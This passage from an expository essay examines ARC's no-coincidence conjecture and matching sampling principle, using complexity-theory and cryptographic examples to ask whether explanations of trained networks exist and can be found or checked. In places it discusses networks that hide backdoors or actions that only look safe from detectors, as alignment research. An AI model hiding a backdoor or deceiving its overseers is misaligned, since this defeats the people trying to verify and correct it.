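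A better design cannot remove the problem entirely either. Aaronson notes that deciding whether some input makes a neural network output 1 is NP-hard. If V accepted strings only for the compiled networks that never produce a forbidden output, those strings would be short certificates for a coNP-hard problem, and NP would equal coNP. So unless NP = coNP, every valid checker accepts a string for at least one network that does produce a forbidden output. This argument doesn't establish how common such networks are, and they might all be contrived. An explicit V could turn out to be very reliable on the networks that people actually train, but researchers would have to discover that by studying V, since it would not follow from the theorem.

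ARC wants a checker that decides on the basis of a structural explanation. It concedes that its conjecture is weaker than this aim, because a checker could satisfy the conjecture with strings that have no natural interpretation as descriptions of structure.

### Low loss is a different kind of property

P is a claim about every input, and compiling a network into a circuit at least preserves that form. But the property ARC hopes to explain in trained networks is low average loss, which a network can have even if its loss is high on a few inputs. A language model's loss on a word is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word before seeing it. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 per word on most texts and 20 on one text in a million. The bad texts raise its average by less than 0.00002, so an explanation of the average could leave them out and still be almost exactly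 right.

A commenter on ARC's proposal urged ARC to show that its abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it wants, and sketched a version about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In this version, a computable process generates text much more predictable than random words. Transformers replace circuits, and low average loss when predicting this text replaces the property P. The commenter conjectured that some deterministic checker meets ARC's two conditions with these substitutions.

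The commenter correctly pointed out that the checker cannot ignore the string and test the transformer on a few inputs, because a few bad results do not disprove a claim about an average. But the string makes a different shortcut possible, because it can be a single text on which the transformer does well.

Suppose an average loss of 3 or less counts as low and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. The checker reads the text in the string, runs the transformer on it, and accepts if the loss is at most 3. A transformer with an average loss of 3 or less must have a loss of 3 or less on at least one text, so the checker is complete. A model that gives every word the same probability, 1/50,000, has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, on every text. Suppose 99% of random transformers never give any word more than ten times that probability. Their loss is then at least 8.5 on every text, so the checker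 rejects every string.

Under these assumptions, the transformer version is true for an uninteresting reason. The accepted string shows that the transformer is not random, but it shows nothing about how the transformer predicts text.

The assumption about random transformers matters. It holds if the initial weights in the output layer are small enough, because no word can then get a much higher score than another. With larger weights, a random transformer might strongly favor some predictions, such as predicting that the latest word will repeat, and a text that repeated one word throughout might get a low loss. If the process runs quickly, the checker could rule out some of these cases by requiring the string to contain the random choices from which the process generates the text. That would exclude any text the process never produces. Whether this is enough depends on the process and on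 how the random transformers are drawn, which the sketch leaves open.

A checker that could choose texts at random would not even need a string. If the average loss is 3, the loss exceeds 6 on at most half of the texts, weighted by how often they occur, so the chance that it exceeds 6 on all of 20 randomly chosen texts is less than one in a million. The checker could draw 20 texts and accept if the loss on any of them is 6 or less. The commenter requires a deterministic checker, which formally rules this out, but pseudorandom texts would probably work as well. ARC abandoned its first attempt, with circuits that always output 1, because of much the same weakness.

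A version of the conjecture for trained networks would be interesting only if it required an explanation of how the network achieves its low loss, not just evidence that it does. Another commenter asked whether it would count as an explanation to say that the network has learned a compressed lookup table of its data and interpolates between the entries. An ARC researcher replied that their best guess at an explanation was something like a model of the distribution of the network's activations, the numbers its units compute as it runs. Such a model would contain many of the regularities the network has learned, such as "Barack" usually being followed by "Obama".

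Such an explanation is short only in a technical sense. For reversible circuits, ARC believes the explanation probably does not need to be much longer than a description of the circuit. If the same were true of neural networks, explaining a network with a trillion weights could still take trillions of symbols.

### Random networks that behave like random functions

Aaronson is happy to think about reversible circuits but warns that they might be very different from machine-learning models in the ways that matter. He and Dunbar therefore asked when the conjecture makes sense for random neural networks. As with circuits, P is surprising only if a network's outputs on different inputs are close to independent.

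In the networks that Dunbar and Aaronson study, each unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer with random weights and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation function, to the total. Take two inputs and let k be the correlation between their totals at some layer. In a very wide network, the correlation at the next layer depends only on k and σ:

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²].

Here E denotes an average, z follows a standard bell curve, and z₁ and z₂ are two such variables with correlation k.

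If k = 0, the formula reduces to the square of σ's average over the bell curve divided by the average of σ², which is zero only if σ's average is zero. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has an average of about 0.40. Two inputs that start out uncorrelated therefore have a correlation of 0.32 after one step, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The correlation keeps rising towards 1, so a random ReLU network's outputs for different inputs become more alike as the network gets deeper.

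Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, from ReLU makes its average zero and reverses the effect. A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually each layer removes about 27% of the remaining correlation. (Aaronson's talk gives the shift as 1/√π, which is too large.) The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that is symmetric about zero, needs no shift.

Dunbar and Aaronson's main theorem is that the correlation between different inputs decays exponentially with depth if and only if σ is nonlinear and has an average of zero in this sense. The proof's central step is to write C(k) as a sum of powers of k with nonnegative coefficients that add up to 1. If the constant term, C(0), is zero and σ is nonlinear, then C(k) is less than k for every k between 0 and 1, because k², k³ and the higher powers are all smaller than k. Each layer therefore reduces any positive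 correlation.

The theorem requires inputs of equal length, none of which is a multiple of another, and weights scaled so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. It also relies on an approximation from Roberts, Yaida and Hanin that neglects effects of order 1/n², where n is the network's width. For the outputs as a whole to approach independence, the width generally has to grow exponentially with the depth.

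On this basis, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, n outputs, and depth proportional to log n. The property corresponding to P is that no input makes every output negative. Aaronson suggests treating an all-negative output as the catastrophic one. As before, the conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker accepts a short string for every network with the property and accepts none for 99% of random networks.

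As printed, this conjecture is almost certainly false, because the property is not rare. There are 2ⁿ inputs and 2ⁿ possible patterns of positive and negative outputs. The last layer's weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so every pattern is equally likely to be missed. At n = 10, a random function from 1,024 inputs to 1,024 patterns misses about 377 patterns, so the all-negative pattern is missing in about 37% of cases. The figure is higher if inputs tend to share patterns. Completeness would require the checker to accept strings for at least 37% of random networks, but soundness would allow this for at most 1%. The conjecture could hold only if random networks sent nearly every input to a different pattern, which random functions do not do.

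The version in Aaronson's talk avoids the problem by having 2n input bits and n outputs. At n = 10, more than a million inputs map to 1,024 possible output patterns, and on average 1,024 of those inputs produce the all-negative pattern. If the outputs are independent, the chance that no input produces it is again about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem is not yet enough to show that the repaired property is rare. The Chebyshev argument requires the probability that two given inputs both produce the all-negative pattern to be very close to 2⁻²ⁿ. At n = 100 that is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so an error of one in a million in the joint distribution of the outputs would be far too large. Dunbar and Aaronson note that they prove only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for reversible circuits it is known to be exponentially small. They say a network might have to be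 exponentially wide to match that.

Even if this gap were closed, the soundness condition would still concern networks with random weights, and the trick of altering the checker would work again. If random networks almost never succeed at a task, the checker could be altered to accept any string that lists a few examples of the task the network gets right. This would hardly change the proportion of random networks with an accepted string. But every network that had learned the task would pass, including any that produced the catastrophic output on some other input. To rule this out, a theorem would need a soundness condition on trained networks, for instance that the checker accepts no string for 99% of the trained networks that produce the catastrophic output on some input.

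## If a short explanation exists, can anyone find it?

If the conjecture is true, every circuit with P has a short string that V accepts, and V can check a candidate quickly. Neither fact helps anyone find the string. A string of 300 bits would be very short by the conjecture's standards, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of that length, far too many to try one by one.

If computers could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, finding the string would be easy. A searcher could check whether any accepted string begins with 0, set the first bit accordingly, and then find the remaining bits one at a time in the same way. Hardly anyone believes computers can do this, but that does not show that this particular search is hard. An example from the conjecture's own domain is better evidence.

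### A circuit whose explanation is a pair of primes

The circuit C′ in ARC's hardness argument leaves its first two blocks of bits unchanged and flips the third unless the first block, x, passes a test. Suppose the test is whether x² leaves remainder a when divided by N, where a and N are fixed whole numbers, and x has enough bits to take every value from 0 to N − 1. Then the circuit has property P exactly when no x passes, meaning that a is not a square modulo N.

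When N = 77 and a = 6, seven bits are enough for x, since 2⁷ = 128. One could establish P by trying all 128 values, but it is quicker to use the factorization 77 = 7 × 11. A square that left remainder 6 on division by 77 would also leave remainder 6 on division by 7, but squares can only leave remainders 0, 1, 2 and 4 on division by 7. So the whole explanation is "77 = 7 × 11, and 6 is not a square modulo 7". With a = 4 instead, the circuit lacks P, because x = 2 passes the test.

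(As before, a longer last block can supply the spare bits that the arithmetic needs. These bits are not what makes such problems hard: as Jordan proved in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013), comparing two reversible circuits is coNP-complete whether or not the comparison includes the spare bits.)

Now let N be the product of two secret primes of about 309 digits each. The explanation is still short, since it is little more than the two primes. A checker can no longer list all the squares, but it can calculate the Jacobi symbol. For an odd prime that does not divide a, this symbol is +1 if a is a square modulo the prime and −1 if it is not. For a product of primes, it is the product of their symbols. If the symbol of a modulo some factor of N is −1, then a is not a square modulo that factor, and so not modulo N either. The checker only has to multiply the two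 factors, compare the result with N, and calculate one symbol.

The symbol modulo N itself is also easy to calculate, even without the factors. The rules shrink the numbers step by step, much as Euclid's algorithm does when it finds a common divisor. For example, the symbol of 6 modulo 77 is the product of the symbols of 2 and 3. The symbol of 2 is −1 because 77 leaves remainder 5 on division by 8. Since 77 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, the symbol of 3 modulo 77 equals the symbol of 77 modulo 3. That is also −1, because 77 leaves remainder 2 on division by 3 and no square does. The symbol of 6 is therefore +1.

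A symbol of +1 is inconclusive, because a may be a square modulo both primes or modulo neither. The number 6 is a square modulo neither 7 nor 11, so the two minus signs cancel and its symbol is +1. The number 4 is a square modulo both, so its symbol is also +1. Of the 60 remainders that share no factor with 77, 30 have the symbol −1, and anyone can see that these are not squares. The other 30 have the symbol +1, and 15 of them are squares.

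Suppose N is the product of two large random primes and a is a random number whose Jacobi symbol modulo N is +1. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm, given N and a but not the primes, can correctly tell whether a is a square modulo N noticeably more than half the time. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali based an encryption scheme on this assumption in 1982. Nobody has proved it, and a large quantum computer could break it by factoring N, but cryptographers have found no efficient attack for ordinary computers.

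Under this assumption, no efficient method can determine whether the circuit has P, let alone find out why. When P fails, finding an input that shows the failure is no easier, because anyone who could find square roots modulo N could factor N. They would square a random number r modulo N, compute a square root s of the result, and about half the time get an s that is neither r nor N − r. The difference between r and s then shares a factor with N. For example, 2² and 9² both leave remainder 4 modulo 77, and 9 − 2 = 7 is a factor of 77.

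V might still accept strings that are easy to find, because an accepted string need not be a proof. For example, V could accept a string that only identifies the two untouched blocks. But suppose an efficient algorithm could find an accepted string for every circuit of this kind that has P. It would also have to find one for nearly every such circuit with the symbol +1 that lacks P. Otherwise, one could tell squares from non-squares by running the algorithm and checking whether V accepts its output. So for these circuits, accepted strings are either hard to find or worthless as evidence about P.

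Half of the numbers with the symbol +1 are non-squares, so P has an even chance of holding in this example, and Gowers's principle does not require a reason for an outcome that likely. A longer list makes P much less likely to hold by chance. Let x pass the test if x² leaves any one of 100 listed remainders, all with the symbol +1. If the list is random, the chance that it contains no squares is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. But someone who knows the factors can easily write down 100 non-squares. The circuit then has a property that would be extremely unlikely with a random list, and the reason fits into a short string.

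Under the same assumption, nobody without the factors can efficiently tell this list from a random one. Multiplying a by 100 random squares gives a list of squares if a is a square and a list of non-squares if it is not, so anyone who could efficiently tell those two kinds of list apart could also tell whether a is a square. Replacing the squares with random entries one at a time shows that nobody without the factors can efficiently tell a list of squares from a random list either. So a circuit can have an outrageous coincidence that has a short explanation but that people without the factors cannot efficiently detect.

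### Refuting random formulas

The list of non-squares is hard to explain because somebody hid two primes. In random 3SAT, a well-studied problem, explanations also seem harder to find than to check, although nobody has hidden anything.

A 3SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, such as "x or y or not z". The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for its variables makes every clause true. A given choice makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ satisfying choices on average. Once m exceeds about 5.2n, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, and nearly every formula is unsatisfiable. But this calculation doesn't prove that any particular formula is unsatisfiable.

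Feige, Kim and Ofek (2006), in *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas*, compared two ways of getting certainty. One is an efficient algorithm that never condemns a satisfiable formula and correctly rejects most random ones. The other is a short witness that an efficient algorithm can check, though perhaps not find. Tzameret (2013), in *Sparser Random 3-SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem*, describes these as average-case versions of the questions whether P = coNP and whether NP = coNP. (P here is again the class of problems.)

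Both tasks get easier as the number of clauses grows. For formulas with n variables, the algorithm in *Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas* (Feige and Ofek, 2007) needs on the order of n^1.5 clauses. Feige, Kim and Ofek proved that most formulas have short witnesses once the number of clauses reaches the order of n^1.4. With 100,000 variables, and ignoring constant factors, these thresholds are about 32 million and 10 million clauses. Between them, most formulas have a short witness that nobody knows how to find in polynomial time. These are still the best known thresholds, according to the survey table in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026).

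The witness works by counting true entries in clauses. In a typical random formula of this kind, a quick calculation shows that any satisfying choice must make an odd number of entries true, either one or three, in all but a limited number of clauses. But no choice can do this for both "x or y or z" and "x or y or not z", because negating z changes the number of true entries by one. Larger groups of clauses conflict in the same way if each variable appears an even number of times and the total number of negations is odd. If a formula contains enough conflicting groups with little enough overlap, every choice leaves more clauses with an even number of true entries than a satisfying choice could, so no satisfying choice exists.

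Checking a list of conflicting groups is easy, but Tzameret says that finding them is hard. At the lowest density, each group has around n^0.2 clauses. With n = 100,000 variables, that is about 10 clauses out of 10 million, which can be chosen in about 3 × 10⁶³ ways. The search method that Feige and colleagues give takes time 2^O(n^0.2 log n), a bound of the same form as the time needed to try every group.

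*Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (2021) proves that such witnesses also exist for formulas designed by an adversary and then randomly perturbed, at about the same density as for purely random formulas.

Random 3SAT is a natural case in which researchers proved that short certificates of unsatisfiability exist and then spent two decades without learning to find them. Somebody may yet learn how. Li and colleagues note that the known lower bounds for related problems rule out one powerful family of algorithms but not all efficient algorithms. The comparison with ARC's conjecture is also limited, because a random formula at these densities is expected to be unsatisfiable, which leaves no coincidence to explain, and because the witnesses are full proofs.

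### Finding short proofs

If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always find short proofs in a system called Resolution, even when they exist. Resolution's main rule is that "Y or x" and "Z or not x" together imply "Y or Z". A Resolution refutation applies this rule until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Most modern satisfiability solvers are based on this method. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) proves that it is NP-hard to find a refutation that is at most polynomially longer than the shortest one.

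Their proof converts any 3SAT formula F into a formula G that describes a supposed Resolution refutation of F. If F is satisfiable, no such refutation exists, and a satisfying assignment for F leads to a short refutation of G. This refutation shows, line by line, that each line of the supposed refutation of F must contain a true literal, which is a contradiction at the empty clause because it has no literals. If F is unsatisfiable, G has no short refutation. An efficient method for finding short refutations would therefore decide whether F is satisfiable.

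For a formula G of size r, the shortest refutation has roughly r lines in the first case and more than roughly 2^√r in the second. At r = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 lines compared with more than 10³⁰. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for formulas of this kind, some line of the short refutation always encodes a satisfying choice for F, which answers the original problem, and that a simple algorithm can extract it.

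V would presumably accept explanations in a much richer language than Resolution. A richer language can make explanations shorter but need not make them easier to find. Frege systems, which resemble the logic in textbooks, can express far more than Resolution. Atserias and Müller recount earlier results that nobody can efficiently find near-shortest proofs in these systems if certain widely used cryptography is secure. Those results require stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. Arteche and colleagues report that for constant-depth Frege, a restricted version, NP-hardness is still unproved for formulas in the standard form. They also show that the basic method of Atserias and Müller cannot prove it.

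NP-hardness rules out an efficient method that works on every formula. Many formulas that come up in practice are much easier, and programs based on Resolution routinely solve large ones from industry. So the theorem is evidence against a finder that works for every circuit, but it is little evidence about whether one could be designed for trained networks.

### Explaining a network while training it

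Someone chose the hidden primes to make them hard to find, and random formulas have no history that could help a search. But training a network is itself a search, which the developer runs and can watch from start to finish. ARC's hope of finding explanations for trained networks rests on this difference.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), ARC founder Paul Christiano wrote that finding explanations was most likely to be the main technical risk in ARC's plan. He admitted that he had no simple, intuitive story for why it should be feasible. But he pointed out that with a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one, finding explanations becomes a well-posed search problem, which developers could attack with the same methods they use to train networks.

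A proof of the conjecture with an explicit V would take only part of that step. Networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each in a direction that improves a score. V only accepts or rejects a string. It may reject a string with one wrong bit just as it rejects gibberish, so a search algorithm would get no signal that it was close. The heuristic estimator that Christiano and his co-authors wanted would guide the search better, because its estimates could improve gradually as an explanation improved.

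Christiano's simplest reason for hope rested on the assumption that the explanation never needs more parameters than the network. If one found networks by trying every setting of the parameters, then trying every possible explanation would take no longer. If one found them by small random changes, then after each change one would start from a good explanation of the previous version and look for an adjustment no larger than the change. Christiano thought it very plausible that an argument of this kind could extend to gradient descent.

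He also explained why the premise about size is false. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to a rule that takes perhaps 200 bits to write down. A correlation between distant cells might have an explanation that involves one particular pattern of 250 cells. Searching blindly through all such patterns would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as long as searching through all 200-bit rules. But a pattern such as a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid, can cause a large correlation only if it often arises by chance. Someone who uses as much computation to examine random cells as it takes to simulate them should therefore find it.

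This led him to conjecture instead that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model. In 2022 he knew of neither a strong argument that this holds in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample. He also thought that if the conjecture were false, that might reveal a deeper problem for alignment. A developer who cannot find explanations that distinguish safe actions from actions that only look safe may also be unable to train any detector to tell them apart.

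The list of non-squares is not a counterexample to the revised conjecture, and it illustrates why watching the search could help. Suppose the person who makes the list does not know the factors of N but knows one non-square a with the symbol +1. They can make the list by multiplying a by each of 100 random squares. If they keep the numbers they squared, this record proves that the entries are either all squares or all non-squares. The probability that the list contains no squares is then one half instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which leaves little coincidence to explain. Keeping the record takes almost no extra work, but recovering it from the finished list would require extracting square roots modulo N.

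A developer who receives only the finished weights is more like someone who receives only the finished list. The weights alone may not be enough to find a short explanation. One reason is program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but hides how it works.

Training also differs from list-making in that it can only reward what can be measured. Low loss can be measured, but people without the factors cannot tell whether a list contains squares. A safety guarantee also may not depend on the hard question. Suppose a network misbehaved only when its input was a square root of a modulo N. If a shares no factor with N, at most four numbers below N qualify, so a random input would almost never trigger the misbehaviour. We can show this without knowing the factors. The bound would not protect against someone who knew the factors and could compute a root.

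Keeping up with training could still take a lot of compute. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), by a researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025, describes one way this could happen. A network may learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects the two. If the search for explanations scores deeper ones higher, it may go on to look for Newton's theory of gravity, which the network never learned. The search could then take arbitrarily more compute than training. The researcher saw no plan for directing the search towards the facts that matter for deception.

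In a 2026 reply, evidently Christiano's, the plan no longer requires that choice for purely computational systems. ARC now hopes to learn a single explanation over the course of training, with roughly as many parameters as the network. The explanation would record the network's learned structure, and further computation would handle unstructured details when someone asks about them. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need about n more bits of explanation. The factors of N would fit within that limit, since together they are about as long as N. But the limit applies only to the length of the extra explanation, so it does not help anyone find the factors.

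In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written on his return as executive director, Christiano treats the two issues as separate bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The second, "much riskier" bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he puts at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

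His evidence for the second bet is the history of mathematics. Mathematicians found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, and he hopes that it can find their explanations too. The record is encouraging, but it includes only phenomena that somebody noticed, so it would omit a coincidence like the list of non-squares. Experiments have not settled the matter either. The algorithm that Winer singles out as a leading success beats random sampling on average over networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to find.

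A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would support the first bet but provide almost no evidence about the second. Suppose, using figures invented to match Christiano's descriptions, that the first bet has a 90% chance of being right and that the second has a 45% chance if the first is right. The chance that both are right is then about 40%. The proof would not make the first bet certain, but even if it did, that figure would rise only to 45%. A proof that explanations, whenever they exist, are always about as easy to find as the phenomena themselves would raise it to 90%.

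## What does "advice" mean, and who would supply it?

The "advice string" in ARC's conjecture differs from advice in complexity theory, and ARC's newer work uses the word in a third way. These differences affect who, if anyone, could write the advice down.

### One string per circuit, or one per length

In the Alignment Research Center's conjecture, each circuit with property P has its own π, and anyone with a working checker V and unlimited time could find it by trying every string up to the permitted length.

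In complexity theory, advice is an extra string that an algorithm receives along with its input. The string depends only on the input's length, so all inputs of the same length share it. The class P/poly consists of the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an advice string of polynomial length. Theorists call this advice nonuniform because it can change arbitrarily from one input length to the next.

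A popular test for prime numbers shows how such advice can help. The test runs a quick calculation on a number m and a candidate a, and every prime passes it. An odd composite m fails for at least three quarters of the candidates, but it can pass if the choice of a is unlucky. For numbers of up to 32 bits, the list 2, 7, 61 is perfect advice, because every odd composite in that range fails for at least one of the three.

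For 1,000-bit numbers, 510 random candidates would almost certainly do. Each composite has a chance of at most 4⁻⁵¹⁰ of passing with all of them, and there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ composites, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A good list therefore exists, although nobody could confirm that a particular list is good by trying it on every composite. (Other fast methods recognise primes without advice.)

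Some advice is impossible to compute. The lecture notes *Non Uniform Computation* describe a problem whose inputs are rows of ones. The number of ones encodes a computer program and some data, and the answer is "yes" if the program eventually halts on that data. There is only one row of each length, so one bit of advice per length gives the answer. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can compute all these bits, but the problem is still in P/poly because the definition requires only that the right bits exist.

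Arora and Barak (2007) open the circuits chapter of *Computational Complexity* with a quotation that describes a similar possibility for the satisfiability problem. Even if P ≠ NP, for each input length there might be a very short program that quickly solves every instance of that length. These programs could exist without anyone having a practical way to find them.

### Matching random sampling

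ARC's newer use of "advice" comes from the matching sampling principle, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states and defends. The principle concerns the average output of a network M, with parameters θ, that turns each input x into a number. For example, if the number is 1 when a separate detector classifies the network's behaviour as catastrophic and 0 otherwise, the average output is the probability of a catastrophe.

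Anyone can estimate an average by running the network on random inputs, but someone who understands the network's structure can sometimes do it with far fewer runs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and they know from the structure that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that directly by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three separate probabilities takes only about three million.

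ARC begins with a simple version of the principle. For every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the parameters θ there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ. G and π satisfy the following three conditions for every tolerance ε > 0.

1. G takes at most a constant factor longer than it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
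3. G is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, G can run for about as long as 10,000 runs of the network would take. Suppose the network outputs 1 on 30% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the squared error can be at most 0.000021, an error of less than half a percentage point. Averaging 10,000 random runs would give the same expected squared error.

"Mechanistic" means that G deduces its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen cases resemble the ones it has seen. Suppose a network has 20 input bits, and π gives only a reason to expect an average output of 0. G then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the runs give no structural reason to change the estimate for the other inputs. If the network always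 outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but G can return 1 only after receiving it.

Without this third condition the principle would be trivial, because random sampling meets the first two on average. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can prove the principle as it stands. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, says that ARC's researchers can still classify most methods as mechanistic or not with some confidence.

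To explain why deduction should be able to keep up with sampling, ARC considers a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a naive estimate gives 50%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. If the difference arises because several gates share inputs, π can include this fact, and G can correct its estimate without running the circuit. If instead only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, π only has to identify those ten bits, and G can try every combination.

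If G has time for only 512 runs, it has to count each untested combination as one half. If the outputs are like coin flips, its expected squared error is about a quarter of the error from 512 random runs. The advantage is modest because the outputs have no further structure to exploit. ARC therefore aims only to match sampling in general. It hopes that an estimator that always matches sampling will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure.

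### Random contexts

This first version has a loophole. The string π can simply state the network's average output, and G can repeat it.

ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input c, called the context. The estimator receives θ, π, c and ε, and has to estimate the average of M(c, x) over random x. π may depend on θ but not on c, so it has to be useful without being tailored to a particular context. If contexts were only 20 bits long, π could list the answers for all 1,048,576 of them, provided θ was large enough to allow a π that long. With 1,000-bit contexts, no such list would fit, so π has to contain more general information about the network.

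The error bound now applies to the average over random contexts. ARC explains that requiring accuracy in every context would be too much. For example, the context could be a program that M runs on x, and G would then have to estimate, without a hint, the average output of any program. The context could also be a list of non-squares like the one in the previous section, which nobody can efficiently tell from a random list without the factors.

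ARC is willing to stand behind this version but says that "on its face the statement is not very useful", because it gives no way to find π.

### An explanation written during training

ARC's answer is its "train and explain" version. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The seed contains every random choice in the training run, such as the initial weights and the selection of training examples at each step. An explaining algorithm E writes π. E receives the same seed, so it can repeat the whole run and inspect every step.

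The statement again requires an estimator G for every architecture M. Given that G, every training algorithm T must have an explaining algorithm E whose running time is at most a constant times that of T. G must then satisfy the same three conditions as before for every ε, with its error averaged over random contexts and random seeds.

(The constant must not depend on T. Otherwise the limit would permit any amount of computation for any single training run.)

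If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total cost would be double that of training alone. ARC considers that a small price for avoiding catastrophe. But the statement would also hold with a constant of 1,000, and few developers could afford a thousand times the cost of training.

ARC is also unsure whether E has enough time. One possible approach treats π as a compressed form of θ. Suppose we had an estimator that needs no advice and works unless a much shorter program can quickly reproduce the parameters. If θ had special structure, π would be that shorter program, and G would apply the simpler estimator to π. The intuition is that any structure that could mislead an estimator also makes θ compressible. However, ARC says it is unclear whether a training process could have time to find parameters with special structure when no explaining process has time to find the compression.

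### Does anyone know how to write E?

Under the train-and-explain version, the developer would supply the advice by running E. But the statement has the form "for every T there is an E", so E can depend on T in any way, and the statement gives no method for constructing E from T.

If T ignores its seed and always produces the same parameters θ, and a good π exists for that θ, then some program E simply prints π. This E meets the time limit because printing π takes at most a constant factor longer than printing θ. So for this T, the train-and-explain version guarantees no more than the version that ARC called not very useful, and writing E still requires finding π.

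With a long random seed, E can no longer store a separate π for every run, but it can still store facts that help with all runs. For example, the pool of training data is part of T. Suppose the data include many products of two secret primes, and the only adequate explanations of the resulting networks involve those primes. The statement could still be true, because an E with the primes written into its code exists, but nobody without the primes could write that E. The primes would then be a kind of nonuniform advice that depends on the training algorithm but not on the seed. Explanations may never need such facts, since the network has not learned the primes either, but the statement doesn't settle whether they do.

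Cryptographers have a similar problem with hash functions, which turn messages of any length into strings of a fixed length. There are more messages than strings, so some pair of messages, called a collision, must produce the same string. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) points out that there is therefore always a short, fast program that prints a collision. For a good hash function, nobody knows which two messages to put in the program.

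This makes some security theorems empty. For example, the theorem "if there is an efficient attack on this protocol, then there is an efficient program that finds collisions" is trivially true, because such a program exists whether or not there is an attack. Rogaway proposes that theorems instead give an explicit construction that turns any attack into a collision-finder. Then anyone who knows how to break the protocol also knows how to find a collision.

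The equivalent here would be an explicit procedure that takes the code of any training algorithm T and returns a suitable E. ARC appears to be looking for something like this. It imagines E working in parallel with training, building up π as T builds up structure in θ. One of its research problems, about a simple two-layer network, is to find an algorithm that takes the full record of a training run and outputs π. But a proof of the train-and-explain version could establish that a suitable E always exists without providing such a procedure.

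The estimator G raises the same difficulty, because the principle claims only that a G exists for each architecture. ARC shows that solving the case in which M can run any program within a time limit would be enough, since the program can then imitate any other architecture. Researchers would then have to find only one G, which would work for every network.

### Can anyone check the advice?

The matching sampling principle has no counterpart to the no-coincidence conjecture's soundness condition. It requires G's estimate to be accurate when G is given a good π, but it does not limit how inaccurate the estimate could be when π is false.

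ARC thinks this is acceptable for two reasons. First, a solution to the train-and-explain version already guarantees accuracy, on average over training runs, if the developer uses the π that E produces. Second, some true and important facts about a network have no short proof.

ARC's example is a training algorithm, T, that tries many random settings of the parameters and keeps an unlucky one. Suppose there are 2²⁰ settings, about a million. Each gives a circuit whose output depends on ten bits, and a fair coin flip decides whether the output is 0 or 1 for each of the 1,024 combinations. T keeps the circuit with the highest average output. The averages have a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the highest of the million is about 0.576, nearly five standard deviations above the mean of 0.5.

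Suppose G has time for 100 runs. About 58 of them return one. A mechanistic estimator treats the other 924 combinations as half ones and half zeros, so it returns about 0.507. Its squared error is about 0.0047, roughly twice the 0.0024 expected from sampling. To do better, G needs the information that T picked an extreme case. E observed the selection and can include this in π, but E has no short way to prove it, so G has to accept the claim without proof.

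G could check such a claim if it had more time. ARC considers a version of the principle in which G must be able to verify its advice and gets |θ| times as much time, where |θ| is the number of bits in θ. In the example |θ| is 20, so G would have time for 2,000 runs and could try all 1,024 combinations. For a network with a trillion parameters, the factor would be at least a trillion. ARC does not expect that much computation to be feasible for anyone.

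A developer who runs E can reasonably trust it. An outside auditor who receives only θ and π has less reason to trust π, because ARC's guarantee depends on π having come from E. The auditor could compare G's estimates with random samples in a few contexts, but this would reveal only errors large or common enough for sampling to detect. To be sure where π came from, the auditor would have to observe the training run or repeat it.

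### Why watch training?

A network's finished weights may conceal how it works. Hilton gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a network's behaviour. There may be no efficient way to tell whether a given network has one, but an estimator could take the backdoor into account if the advice identified it.

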